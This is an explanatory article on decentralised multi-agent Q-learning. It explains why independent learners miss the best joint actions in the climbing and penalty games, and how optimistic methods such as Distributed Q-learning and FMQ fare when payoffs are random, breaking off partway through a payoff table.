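# Decentralised multi-agent Q-learning and its coordination failures

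## Learning alone among other learners

Decentralised multi-agent Q-learning is a family of methods in which several agents act in the same world and each learns what to do from its own actions and rewards. An agent is any system that makes repeated choices, such as a traffic-light controller, a warehouse robot or a player in a game. The agents have no model of the world, do not plan ahead and have no central controller. These methods are a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

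Almost all of these methods descend from Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989 for a single agent. Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best behaviour if the agent gets enough experience of an environment that stays the same. The guarantee no longer holds when several agents learn at once, because each agent's environment then includes other agents whose behaviour keeps changing. Researchers have nevertheless run Q-learners side by side since the early 1990s, when *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tan, 1993) compared independent agents with cooperating ones. Some teams coordinate within a few dozen rounds, some settle on an arrangement that is worse for every member than another they could have reached, and some never settle.

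### Q-learning with one agent

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the agent observes the state of the world (for example, its position in a maze), picks one action from a fixed list, receives a reward, which may be negative, and moves to a new state. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over time, but later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives k steps from now is multiplied by γ^k, where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

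A Q-learner keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action. This number, the Q-value, is a running estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking the action in that state. After every step the agent corrects a single entry. If it took action a in state s, received the reward r and landed in state s′, the correction is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

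where the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available in the new state. The expression in square brackets is the surprise, the difference between what the step turned out to be worth and what the table predicted. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the surprise goes into the table.

Suppose the table gives a value of 4 to turning left at a junction. The agent turns left, receives a reward of 2 and reaches a state whose best action has a value of 5. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the step was worth 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5, which is 2.5 more than predicted. The agent adds a tenth of that difference, and the entry becomes 4.25. If the next left turn leads to the same state but brings a reward of −3, the step is worth 1.5, which is 2.75 less than predicted. Ordinary Q-learning uses the same α for decreases as for increases, so the entry falls by a tenth of that difference, to 3.975.

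To act, the agent looks up the entries for its current state and takes the action with the highest value. Q-learning works without search in the sense that the agent simulates no futures when it chooses. A chess program does search, using the rules of the game as a model to play out many continuations before it commits to a move. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods* uses the word "planning" for any computation that takes a model as input and produces or improves a policy. A Q-learner can still take later rewards into account without planning, because accurate values already sum up the rewards to come, so picking the highest one is enough.

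The agent gives up speed of learning. Sutton and Barto compared agents in a maze of 47 squares with a reward only at the goal. A plain Q-learner needed about 25 runs to reach near-optimal performance. The same learner needed about three when it also built a model from its experience and practised on 50 simulated steps after every real one. The plain learner was slow because each run extended its knowledge only one move further back from the goal.

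An agent that always took the highest-valued action might never discover that another one is better, so it must sometimes explore. Under ε-greedy exploration it picks an action at random with a small probability ε, say 0.1, and otherwise takes the best one in its table. Boltzmann exploration, or softmax, makes the choice depend on how far apart the values are. The agent picks action a with probability

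P(a) = e^(Q(a)/T) / Σ e^(Q(b)/T)

where the sum runs over all its actions b, and T is a parameter known as the temperature. Take two actions with values of 5 and 4. At T = 10 the agent picks the better one 52% of the time, which is close to tossing a coin. At T = 1 the figure is 73%, and at T = 0.1 it is practically 100%. A Boltzmann explorer therefore tries a slightly inferior action often and a terrible one seldom, while an ε-greedy explorer does not distinguish between them. Under either rule designers often use decaying exploration, lowering ε or T as learning goes on so that random actions become rarer.

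Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the table converges to the correct values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The values must be stored in a look-up table rather than approximated by a formula. Rewards must be bounded, and the agent must keep trying every action in every state indefinitely. The learning rate must shrink so that, for each entry in the table, the successive rates add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number. A rate of 1/n at the nth visit meets this condition, but a constant rate of 0.1 does not, because its squares also add up to infinity. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, explain that the corrections must be large enough in total to overcome poor initial values and must shrink fast enough for the values to settle. Finally, the environment's rules must stay fixed, with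 the average reward and the probability of each next state depending only on the current state and the agent's action.

Watkins and Dayan's proof relies on the environment staying fixed. They treat each past step as a card in a growing deck and define an artificial game on that deck. To take an action in the game, a player searches down from the top for cards with the same state and action, accepts each match with probability equal to the learning rate used at that step, and replays what the accepted card records. The agent's current Q-values are exactly the optimal values of this game. As the deck grows, the game averages over more samples of the same rewards and transitions, so it becomes closer to the real environment and the Q-values approach the true ones. If the environment changes during learning, the cards no longer sample a single process, so there is no fixed process for the game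 to approach.

### What changes when the others learn too

A second learner causes this kind of change. For example, two robots, A and B, must meet at one of two doors, north or south, but cannot talk to each other. Each receives 10 if they pick the same door and 0 otherwise. There is only one state, so a Q-value is an estimate of the reward for choosing a door. While B goes north 80% of the time, going north is worth 8 to A and going south is worth 2. If B later learns to go south 80% of the time, those two values swap. A's table of Q-values is then wrong, even though the rules of the game have not changed. This problem is called non-stationarity.

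*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) explains that an agent that ignores its teammates learns the value of its actions averaged over whatever the teammates did during training. The way the teammates explore therefore affects what the agent learns. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studies a game with the same payoffs as the two doors. If both agents always choose at random, each action's value tends to 5, and neither agent has a reason to prefer either action. With Boltzmann exploration and a falling temperature, the agents coordinated quickly, and over 100 trials they ended up at each of the two matching outcomes about half the time. When one door gains a lead by chance, a robot goes there more often, which raises that door's value for its partner, and this repeats until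 both go there.

Non-stationarity removes the convergence guarantee, but it doesn't make failure certain. In *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Littman (1994) called training two Q-learners together "not mathematically justified" and warned that both may stop learning too early. He also noted that some researchers had reported striking success with it. In September 2026, Amato described it as an open question which assumptions would make independent Q-learning converge, and what it would converge to.

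The standard framework for such problems is the Markov game, or stochastic game. It has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions and a reward function. At every step all the agents choose actions at the same time, and these choices form the joint action. The current state and the joint action determine each agent's reward and the probability of each next state. A Markov game with one agent is the ordinary setting of Q-learning. If there is only one state, the game is a matrix game, which can be written as a table of payoffs. In the basic definition, every agent sees the whole state.

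What learners end up doing depends heavily on how their rewards are related. In a team game, all agents receive the same reward, like the robots at the doors. In a zero-sum game, there are two players and one's gain is the other's loss, as in rock, paper, scissors. In a general-sum game, the rewards have no fixed relation. For example, two sellers in one market compete for customers, but both do well if prices stay high. Maisonhaute and colleagues caution that the collective outcome may be inefficient even when all the agents maximise their own rewards.

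Game theory describes the places where learning might come to rest as Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Suppose that the south door is now a less useful place to meet, so that both robots receive the following rewards:

| | B goes north | B goes south |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes north** | 10 | 0 |
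| **A goes south** | 0 | 6 |

Meeting at the north door is an equilibrium, since a robot that switches alone drops from 10 to 0. Meeting at the south door is also an equilibrium, since a robot that switches alone loses 6. Two robots at the south door would both be better off if they moved north together, but neither can make that happen alone. One equilibrium of a game can therefore be worse for every player than another.

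Which door the robots settle on depends on what each has seen the other do. If B goes north with probability p, A earns an average of 10p by going north and 6(1 − p) by going south, and the two are equal at p = 0.375. When both robots start by choosing at random, p is 0.5 and the averages are 5 and 3, so the robots tend to learn to go north, the better door. But if B has learned to go south more than 62.5% of the time, A will correctly learn that south is its better choice.

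Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) point out in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* that the best joint policy in a team game is always an equilibrium, because it already gives every agent the most it can get. General-sum games have no such guarantee. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The only equilibrium is therefore mutual betrayal, which leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

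### Three ways to run a team

Most of what follows is about independent learners. An independent learner is an agent that learns values only for its own actions and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. Claus and Boutilier gave the term its usual meaning. After each round of a game without states, an independent learner records only its own action and the reward. When every agent runs ordinary Q-learning in this way, the method is called independent Q-learning, or decentralised Q-learning in some papers.

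Other teams learn the values of joint actions. Claus and Boutilier's "joint action learners" observe their teammates' actions, store a value for every combination of actions, and count how often each teammate has chosen each action. They need the counts because even if A knows that north-north is worth 10 and south-south is worth 6, its best choice depends on where B is likely to go. Central Q-learning doesn't need these predictions because a single controller uses one table over the whole team's joint actions to pick the best one and assign each agent its part. In a team game whose state is fully visible, this is single-agent Q-learning with a very long list of actions, so the guarantee of Watkins and Dayan applies again.

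A team can also plan. A computer with a model of the task can search possible futures for good joint behaviour before the agents act, as programs do when they route fleets of robots or play the cooperative card game Hanabi.

According to Amato, the most common methods in current research are mixtures that use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, often in a simulator, the algorithm has access to information about all the agents and produces policies that each agent can later run on its own observations. This works only if there is a separate training phase in which somebody can gather that information.

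### Why leave the agents on their own?

The most obvious reason for agents to learn independently is the size of the table. Matignon and colleagues give the example of seven agents with six actions each. Independent learners store 7 × 6 = 42 values per state in total, while a table over joint actions needs 6^7 = 279,936. An eighth agent would add six values to the independent learners' total but multiply the joint table by six, to about 1.68 million values per state. A larger table also takes longer to learn, because a Q-learner has to try each entry many times before its value is reliable.

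The number of joint actions does not always grow with the number of agents, though. Albrecht, in *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research*, gives the example of 1,000 controls, each with k possible settings, which a designer divides among N agents. There are k^1000 joint actions whatever N is. The argument for independent learning still holds, because each agent has fewer actions to consider as N grows. Two agents have k^500 actions each, while a thousand agents have only k each.

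Agents often could not learn joint values even if they had room to store them. A joint action learner has to see what its teammates do, and Matignon and colleagues consider this hard with many robots, which must rely on sensors and on far from trivial methods of recognising actions. Agents could instead tell each other their actions, but a communication channel may be missing or too slow. Amato adds that decentralised learning is unavoidable when agents must learn while they operate, with no earlier phase in which a central algorithm can observe all of them. Robustness is another reason to decentralise, since a team without a central controller can carry on when one machine fails, if the remaining agents can do the work.

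Matignon and colleagues list robot arms, teams of robots that move objects together and urban traffic control among the early applications of decentralised reinforcement learning. Traffic remains an active field. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (Donatus, Ter and Udekwe, 2025) surveys work on traffic signals, connected vehicles, logistics and on-demand transport, some with centralised training and some without. A city's signals suit the decentralised approach well because each junction has its own sensors and a short list of possible light phases. The survey lists non-stationarity and the gap between simulators and real streets among the problems that still hinder deployment.

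The drawback is that an independent learner cannot determine why it got a bad result. When an action that used to bring a high reward suddenly brings a low one, a teammate may have changed its policy, a teammate may have been exploring, or the game may simply involve chance. The agent receives the same low reward in each case, but it should adapt if a teammate's policy has changed for good and ignore the result if the teammate was only exploring. Exploration alone produces a lot of this noise. Matignon and colleagues point out that if each of n agents explores with probability ε, then at least one of them explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With seven agents that each explore on a tenth of their moves, at least one acts at random on 52% of steps.

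## The climbing and penalty games: how independent Q-learning settles for less

An independent learner lowers its estimate of an action's value whenever a round goes badly, even if its teammate was the cause. It can therefore abandon the team's best plan, as happens in two games proposed by Claus and Boutilier, the climbing game and the penalty game. In both, two agents repeatedly choose among three actions each and receive the same reward. Researchers still use these games as tests. For example, *QSIM* (2026), which proposes a way to stop multi-agent learners from overestimating the values they learn, includes a rearranged version of the climbing game.

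### The climbing game

Call the agents A and B, and their actions high, middle and low. A picks the row, B picks the column, and both receive the reward in the cell where their choices meet:

| | B plays high | B plays middle | B plays low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays high** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **A plays middle** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **A plays low** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best payoff is 11, when both agents play high. This is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone gets −30 or 0. Both playing middle is another equilibrium, worth 7. Both playing low is worth 5 and is not an equilibrium, since A could get 6 by switching to middle.

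At the start neither agent has learned anything, so each faces a partner that chooses more or less at random. Matignon and colleagues calculate what A's actions are worth against a partner that plays each action a third of the time:

- high: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 = −6.33
- middle: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 = −5.67
- low: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 = 1.67

A's highest possible payoff is 11 from high, 7 from middle and 5 from low, but its average payoffs rank the actions in the opposite order. B's averages are −6.33 for high, −7.67 for middle and 3.67 for low, so B also prefers low.

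There is no error in these averages. A Q-learner that tries high many times against a random partner should arrive at about −6.33, and more data only brings it closer to that number. The trouble is that a single number has to cover three different outcomes. Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, trace this to the learning rule: the reward depends on the joint action, but each agent stores it under its own action alone. What the agent learns is

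Q(own action) = Σ P(joint action | own action) × Q(joint action)

where the sum runs over all joint actions, and the probabilities depend on what the partner happens to be doing. Fulda and Ventura call the result action shadowing, since an action with a better average hides one with more potential. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, call it relative overgeneralisation, and Matignon and colleagues speak of shadowed equilibria.

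The same thing happens in a game that Garrido-Merchán (2026) describes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* It has three equilibria, worth 10, 6 and 4, and a reward of −20 when one agent plays for the 10 and the other for the 6. Against a random partner, the three actions average −3.33, −4.67 and 1.33, so the learners settle on the outcome worth 4. The rewards for the action that can bring 10 span 30 points, while those for the cautious action span only 4, so averaging over an unpredictable partner lowers the value of the better action far more.

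### From 5 to 7, and no further

Learners in Garrido-Merchán's game stay at the safe outcome because it is an equilibrium, but in the climbing game the safe outcome is not an equilibrium, so they move away from it. Claus and Boutilier tracked two learners using Boltzmann exploration over 2,500 rounds of the climbing game, starting at a temperature of 10,000.

Both agents first settle on low, for a reward of 5. While B keeps playing low, A occasionally tries middle and earns 6, so A eventually switches. Once A mostly plays middle, B earns 6 from low and 7 from middle, so B switches too.

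The learners then stay at 7. If A alone switches to high, the reward drops to −30, and if A alone switches to low, it drops to 0. If B alone switches, the reward drops to −30 for high and 6 for low. To reach 11, both must switch to high in the same round, and do so often enough for high to look good to each of them.

Even moving from a payoff of 5 to 7 requires each agent to have a partner that has nearly stopped exploring. Suppose B plays low most of the time and divides its other moves evenly between high and middle. Then middle is better than low for A only if B plays low more than 92% of the time, because A's playing middle when B plays high gives a payoff of -30. For B to then switch to middle, A must play middle about 95% of the time.

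Ordinary exploration is very unlikely to move the pair from a reward of 7 to one of 11. If both agents play middle but choose at random on 10% of their moves, they both play high about once in 900 rounds. When A plays high, B is 28 times as likely to play middle as high, and A then receives −30. With a small learning rate, A's value for high settles near −27.6, while its value for middle stays at about 5.7. If B were choosing only between high and middle, it would have to play high on more than 47% of rounds for high to be A's better choice.

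Learners show the same drift towards safety in games with only two actions. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or settle for hares. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who hunts it alone gets nothing. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) finds that if even one of two learners explores enough, both reach the equilibrium that is the better choice against an unpredictable partner. They stay there after exploration fades, whether or not that equilibrium has the highest payoff.

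Learners can also go wrong when the average rewards favour the right action. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, give an example with two actions, X and Y. Both agents receive 12 if they both play X and 2 if they both play Y. If they differ, the one that played X gets 0 and the other gets 6. Against a partner that chooses at random, X earns 6 on average and Y earns 4. But by chance, one agent may play X, Y, X, Y in the first four rounds while the other plays Y, X, Y, X. Each then gets 0 whenever it plays X and 6 whenever it plays Y, so it moves towards Y. Corrado and Hanna studied policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of choosing by stored values, but Q-learners would receive the same misleading rewards.

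In one of Corrado and Hanna's less abstract tasks, two agents must push a boulder together, and both receive a penalty if only one pushes. At the start of learning, both agents are unlikely to push at the same time, so pushing has a lower average reward than staying away. They report that early learning led agents away from the best joint action in this way in most of their games. They had to rescale some of the rewards to study the effect of unlucky samples separately.

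### The penalty game

Here the actions are left, centre and right, and k is a penalty, equal to zero or a negative number:

| | B plays left | B plays centre | B plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays left** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **A plays centre** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **A plays right** | k | 0 | 10 |

This game has two best outcomes, both agents playing left and both playing right, each of which brings 10. Even an agent that knew the whole payoff table would not know which to aim for, and if one agent plays left and the other right, they receive k. If both toss a coin between left and right, they earn an average of (10 + k)/2, which is −45 when k is −100. The difficulty of settling on the same best outcome is the equilibrium selection problem, which Matignon and colleagues call Pareto-selection. Game theorists often use "equilibrium selection" more broadly, for any choice among equilibria, including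 a choice between a good one and a poor one. In the narrower sense, the problem exists only if combining actions from different best outcomes gives a lower payoff. If k were 10, every combination of left and right would be equally good, and the agents would not need to agree on one.

Centre never brings a penalty, but its reward is at most 2. Against a random partner, the expected reward is (10 + k)/3 for left or right and 2/3 for centre, so centre looks best when k is below −8. At k = −100, the expected reward is −30 for left or right and 0.67 for centre.

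Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty k between 0 and −100 and averaged the results over 100 trials. The larger the penalty, the less often the agents reached one of the two best outcomes. At −100, they regarded convergence to centre as virtually certain. Once one agent mostly plays centre, the other's best reply is also centre, which reinforces the first agent's choice. When the penalty is small, a few early matches at left or right can make that action look good to both agents.

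### Agents that see each other's actions

Claus and Boutilier tested whether agents could avoid these problems by watching each other. They used joint-action learners, which keep a value for each joint action. In the game with the payoffs of the two doors, these agents coordinated only slightly sooner than independent learners. In the penalty game, both kinds of learner showed the same general pattern as the penalty grew.

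The extra information makes little difference because of how the agents use it. To choose, a joint-action learner needs one number for each of its own actions, and it obtains that number by averaging:

EV(own action) = Σ P(partner's action) × Q(own action, partner's action)

The probabilities are the agent's beliefs about its partner, based on counts of the partner's past actions. In the climbing game, A may have learned all nine rewards correctly and know that both playing high is worth 11. But if B has so far played each action a third of the time, A's expected values are −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67. An independent learner would reach the same values by trial and error and make the same choice. Claus and Boutilier attribute the small advantage of joint-action learners to larger differences between their values, which make a Boltzmann explorer favour the better action slightly more.

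Counting can even slow the agents down. Suppose A played low for the first 100 rounds of the climbing game and has now switched to middle for good. B prefers middle to low only if it believes that A will play middle with probability above 5/6. B's belief is the share of all past rounds in which A played middle, so B has to see middle more than 500 times before it switches too. Claus and Boutilier found in early experiments that basing beliefs only on recent rounds helped.

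Central Q-learning would solve both games, because its controller chooses for both agents. Garrido-Merchán warns that although the joint table gives the best reward the team can get, agents that choose separately may still pick parts of different best joint actions. Claus and Boutilier had joint-action learners favour actions whose best possible reward was high, a form of optimism that independent learners can adopt too.

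### Five coordination problems

Matignon and colleagues distinguish five problems that can stop independent learners from coordinating in team games. One is equilibrium selection, which arises in the penalty game but not in the climbing game, where only one joint action is best. Another is non-stationarity, which affects both games. In the climbing game, for example, low stops being B's best reply once A moves to middle.

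Random payoffs are a further problem. Suppose that when both agents played middle in the climbing game, they received 14 or 0 with equal probability instead of a certain 7. If B then received 0 for middle, it could not distinguish bad luck from A having played low.

The agents also have to cope with each other's exploration, which Matignon and colleagues call the alter-exploration problem. The problem grows with the size of the team. With ten agents that each explore on 10% of their moves, at least one acts at random in 65% of rounds. To bring this down to 10%, each agent would have to limit exploration to about 1% of its moves, and would take much longer to try everything. Agents that adapt too quickly to a teammate's random action also disturb the others in turn, and the team can lose a good joint policy it had already learned.

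The remaining problem is the shadowed equilibrium, which Matignon and colleagues define by comparing the payoffs when one agent alone departs from each joint action. In the climbing game, a lone departure can yield −30 if both agents were playing high or both were playing middle, but 0 at worst if both were playing low, so both playing low shadows the two equilibria. In the penalty game, both playing centre shadows the two best outcomes whenever k is negative. Shadowing does not always mislead the learners. At k = −5, left still earns 1.67 on average against a partner who plays at random, while centre earns only 0.67.

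Fulda and Ventura use a shorter list of problems. They prove that cooperating Q-learners choose the best joint action if each has learned its own best policy, no other action shadows the best outcome, and there is no equilibrium selection problem.

### How fast exploration fades

Matignon and colleagues tested independent Q-learning on both games, using Boltzmann exploration with a falling temperature. In the climbing game, the learners found the best joint action in 16% of 500 trials. In the penalty game with k = −100, they found one of the two best joint actions in 97% of trials.

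The second figure is surprising, because Claus and Boutilier expected agents to end up at centre with a penalty this large. Much of the difference comes from decaying exploration. Matignon and colleagues tuned the schedule for each game, largely by trial and error. When they varied it in the penalty game, the success rate ranged from 0% to 96.6%. Each of their 1,000 trials per schedule lasted 3,000 rounds, and the temperature shrank by a constant factor after every round:

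| Starting temperature | Factor per round | Temperature falls below 1 after | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.9 | about 80 rounds | 0% |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | about 850 rounds | 61.7% |
| 5,000 | 0.995 | about 1,700 rounds | 84% |
| 5,000 | 0.997 | about 2,830 rounds | 96.6% |
| 5,000 | 0.998 | not within the trial | 73.4% |
| 500 | 0.995 | about 1,240 rounds | 85.3% |
| 100 | 0.995 | about 920 rounds | 84.8% |

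With a factor of 0.9, the agents almost stop exploring after 80 rounds, when they have seen very little. With 0.998, the temperature is still about 12 when the trial ends, so their choices have not settled. The starting temperature hardly matters, as the three schedules with a factor of 0.995 show. Claus and Boutilier used factors of 0.9 and 0.99 for their published penalty game curves, and these are the two least successful factors here.

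Slow cooling probably helps because it gives the agents time to drop either left or right. Suppose that A, by chance, plays left on 30% of rounds, right on 20% and centre on the rest. With k = −100, B's expected reward is 10 × 0.3 − 100 × 0.2 = −17 for left and −28 for right. Both are worse than centre, which gives 1. At a moderate temperature B still tries all three, but right less often than left. Left therefore has a higher expected reward than right for A too, and the difference grows. Once both agents rarely play right, the penalty hardly ever occurs, and matching at left earns 10, compared with 2 for matching at centre.

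The climbing game is harder because one of its two equilibria has an advantage from the start. While B mostly plays low, A earns 6 from middle and nothing from high, so A moves towards middle.

The learning rate may also have contributed to the good result. Matignon and colleagues set it to 0.9 in both games, so each Q-value mostly reflected the latest reward. At this rate, an agent that values playing left at −90 and then receives 10 for it raises the value to 0. At a learning rate of 0.1, the value would rise only to −80.

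Slow schedules require long training. Claus and Boutilier point out that as exploration becomes rarer, each switch to a better joint action takes longer, and if the learning rate is also falling, the agents need even more experience to correct their early estimates. Matignon and colleagues tested a version of the penalty game for larger teams, lengthening the trials from 10,000 rounds for two agents to 80,000 for five and slowing the cooling to match. Independent Q-learners then found a best joint action in every trial when the rewards were deterministic. Matignon and colleagues still consider such schedules hard to choose in practice, because a good choice depends on the task and requires a close understanding of how the algorithm behaves.

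*Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) also finds, through mathematical analysis, that exploration affects where learning ends. The points where learning can settle depend on the agents' exploration temperatures as well as on the game. Some games with a single Nash equilibrium have several such points when the two agents use different temperatures.

More elaborate algorithms have failed on the same two games. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, tested nine algorithms that use neural networks instead of tables, in episodes of 25 rounds. Six of the algorithms had information about the whole team during training. In the penalty game with k = 0, all nine earned about 250 per episode, or 10 per round. With penalties of −25, −50, −75 and −100, all nine earned about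 50, or 2 per round, which is what agents get by always meeting at centre. In the climbing game, a team earns 175 per episode by always playing middle and 275 by always playing high. Seven of the algorithms averaged 170 or 175. Independent Q-learning had the highest average, 195 over five runs, but its results varied widely between runs.

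## The noisy climbing game: optimistic learners and the problem of chance

In the climbing game, an independent learner gives up on playing high because its partner is mostly playing something else during its early attempts. An optimistic learner ignores or discounts bad results because it assumes that its teammates caused them. If the teammates are going to improve, an action's best result so far is a better guide to its value than its average result. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still counts optimistic Q-learning among the existing methods for agents that learn without any information about each other. However, when payoffs depend on chance, an optimistic learner can mistake a lucky result for a sign of what good teamwork could achieve.

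### Remembering only the best result

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced the purest form of optimism, Distributed Q-learning. (Despite the similar name, it is not the ordinary Q-learning that some papers call decentralised.) After each step the agent works out what the step was worth, as in ordinary Q-learning, but stores the result only if it beats the old value:

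q = r + γ max Q_max(s′, a′)

Q_max(s, a) ← the larger of Q_max(s, a) and q

There is no learning rate. A better result replaces the old value completely, and a worse one changes nothing.

In a game with one state, an optimistic learner values an action at the highest reward it has brought so far. Suppose A plays high four times in the climbing game and receives 0, −30, 11 and −30. The average is −12.25, but an optimist values high at 11. Once the agents have tried every combination, A values high, middle and low at 11, 7 and 5, and B values them at 11, 7 and 6. Both therefore play high. In tests by Matignon and colleagues, Distributed Q-learning found the best joint action in all 500 trials, while independent Q-learning found it in 16%.

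The agents did this without reducing exploration over time. In every round of the trial, there was a 10% chance that at least one of them was exploring. A teammate's random move cannot damage what an optimistic agent has learned, so the agents need only enough exploration to find the best joint action.

Starting values matter more here than in ordinary Q-learning. If every action started at 20 in the climbing game, no reward would exceed that value and the agents would learn nothing. Matignon and colleagues therefore started all values at the lowest possible reward.

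### Why optimism works without chance

Lauer and Riedmiller's method is guaranteed to find an optimal joint policy in any deterministic team game, meaning one in which the same joint action in the same state always leads to the same reward and the same next state. The guarantee rests on the fact that each agent's value for an action comes to equal the value of the best joint action that includes it:

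Q_max(s, own action) = max Q(s, own action, others' actions)

where the maximum runs over everything the other agents could do.

One way to prove this is to imagine a central learner that keeps a table over joint actions and updates it from the same steps. Since nothing is random, it can use a learning rate of 1, which overwrites an entry with each new result. All the tables start from the same value, so the equation holds at the start. That value is so low that the central learner's entries can only rise.

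Suppose the equation still holds just before some later step, which takes the team from state s to state s′. To value the step, agent A needs the best value available in s′. By the equation, A's highest value for s′ equals the highest value for s′ in the central table, so A and the central learner calculate the same value q for the step. The central learner writes q into the entry for the joint action the team has just taken. That entry is one of those covered by A's maximum, and it cannot have fallen, so the new maximum is the larger of the old maximum and q, which is also what A stores.

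The equation therefore holds after every step. If the team keeps trying every joint action in every state, the central table converges to the correct values, and each agent's small table converges to the corresponding maxima.

### Agreeing on one of two best outcomes

Learning the correct maximum reward for each action does not solve the equilibrium selection problem. In the penalty game, optimistic learners value both left and right at 10, and agents that break the tie at random match only half the time. In a 2007 test with a penalty of −100, optimistic learners with no rule for such ties reached one of the two best outcomes in 50.6% of trials.

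Distributed Q-learning has a second rule for this case. Each agent stores its current policy separately from its values, and changes the policy only when the policy's action no longer has the highest value. Suppose the agents match at left before they match at right. Both receive 10 in the same round, left becomes the only action that either of them values at 10, and both adopt it. If they later match at right while exploring, the value of right also rises to 10, but it does not exceed the value of left, so neither agent switches. Matignon and colleagues measured a success rate of 100% with this rule.

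The agents never communicate, but they make the same change at the same moment because they receive the same rewards. Wei and Luke point out that this way of breaking ties works only if all the agents use the same method.

### A single random payoff

Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied independent learners in games where failing to coordinate brings a heavy penalty, and proposed noisy versions of the climbing game. In the partly random version, agents that both play middle receive either 14 or 0 with equal probability, instead of a certain 7. The best joint choice is still for both to play high, which gives 11.

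The first time optimistic agents play middle together and are lucky, both raise its value to 14, and no number of zeros can lower it again. Because 14 is more than the 11 they can get from high, they switch to middle. Matignon and colleagues found that the success rate of Distributed Q-learning fell from 100% to 7%.

More exploration does not help, because it gives the agents more chances to come across the misleading 14. When Wei and Luke tuned Distributed Q-learning for this game, they ended up with no random exploration, and the algorithm still succeeded in only 28% of runs.

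The same thing happened in the larger penalty game that Matignon and colleagues designed for two to five agents. Distributed Q-learning succeeded in every trial when the safe outcome's payoff was always 2, but failed in every trial when that payoff was random and sometimes 12.

Random transitions between states cause the same error. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads to a state worth 100 with probability 0.01, and otherwise to a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, the action is worth 0.9 on average, but an optimistic learner that has reached the good state once values it at 90 from then on.

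### Counting how often the best result recurs

Kapetanakis and Kudenko's remedy was the frequency maximum Q-value rule, or FMQ. The agent learns ordinary Q-values, but when it chooses an action it adds a bonus for a high reward that recurs often:

E(a) = Q(a) + c × F(a) × R_max(a)

Here R_max(a) is the highest reward that action a has brought, F(a) is the fraction of plays of a that brought that reward, and c is a weight the designer sets. The agent then applies Boltzmann exploration to E instead of Q.

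If c = 10 and A's partner plays each action a third of the time in the partly random game, high has an average of −6.33 for A and yields its maximum of 11 in a third of rounds, so E = −6.33 + 10 × 11/3 = 30.3. Middle has an average of −5.67 but yields its maximum of 14 in only a sixth of rounds, so E = 17.7. For low, E = 18.3. High has the highest E, although it has the worst average and middle has the highest maximum. In tests reported by Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat in *A study of FMQ heuristic in cooperative multi-agent games*, FMQ found the best joint action in 100% of trials of this game.

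They also found that FMQ depended heavily on how exploration faded. When the agents explored on a constant 10% of their moves, FMQ succeeded in only 23% of trials, even in the original climbing game. This is because FMQ calculates F from all of an action's past plays, including those made before the agents first coordinated. Suppose an agent has played high 200 times before its partner first joins it and they receive 11. The agent has now received its maximum once in about 200 attempts, so F is about 0.005 and the bonus is about 0.55, which is too small to affect its choices much.

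In the improved version, recursive FMQ, F jumps to 1 whenever an action brings a new highest reward. After that, the agent updates F like a running average:

F(a) ← (1 − α_f) F(a) + α_f if the reward equals the maximum

F(a) ← (1 − α_f) F(a) if the reward is lower

where α_f is a small learning rate. F also decides how optimistic the agent is about the action:

E(a) = (1 − F(a)) × Q(a) + F(a) × Q_max(a)

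The agent uses the best reward when F is 1, as in Distributed Q-learning, and the ordinary Q-value when F is 0. This removes the weight c. Recursive FMQ also borrows the rule that an agent changes its policy only when its current action no longer has the highest evaluation.

If both agents keep playing middle in the partly random game, F for middle settles near 0.5 and its Q-value near 7, so E for middle is about 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 14 = 10.5. When they first play high together, both receive 11, F for high jumps to 1, and E for high becomes 11. Both agents then switch to high in the same round. Matignon and colleagues report that recursive FMQ succeeded in 100% of trials with constant exploration.

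### When every payoff is random

In Kapetanakis and Kudenko's fully random climbing game, each pair of actions has two equally likely rewards:

| | B plays high | B plays middle | B plays low |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays high** | 10 or 12 | 5 or −65 | 8 or −8 |
| **A plays middle** | 5 or −65 | 14 or 0 | 12 or 0 |
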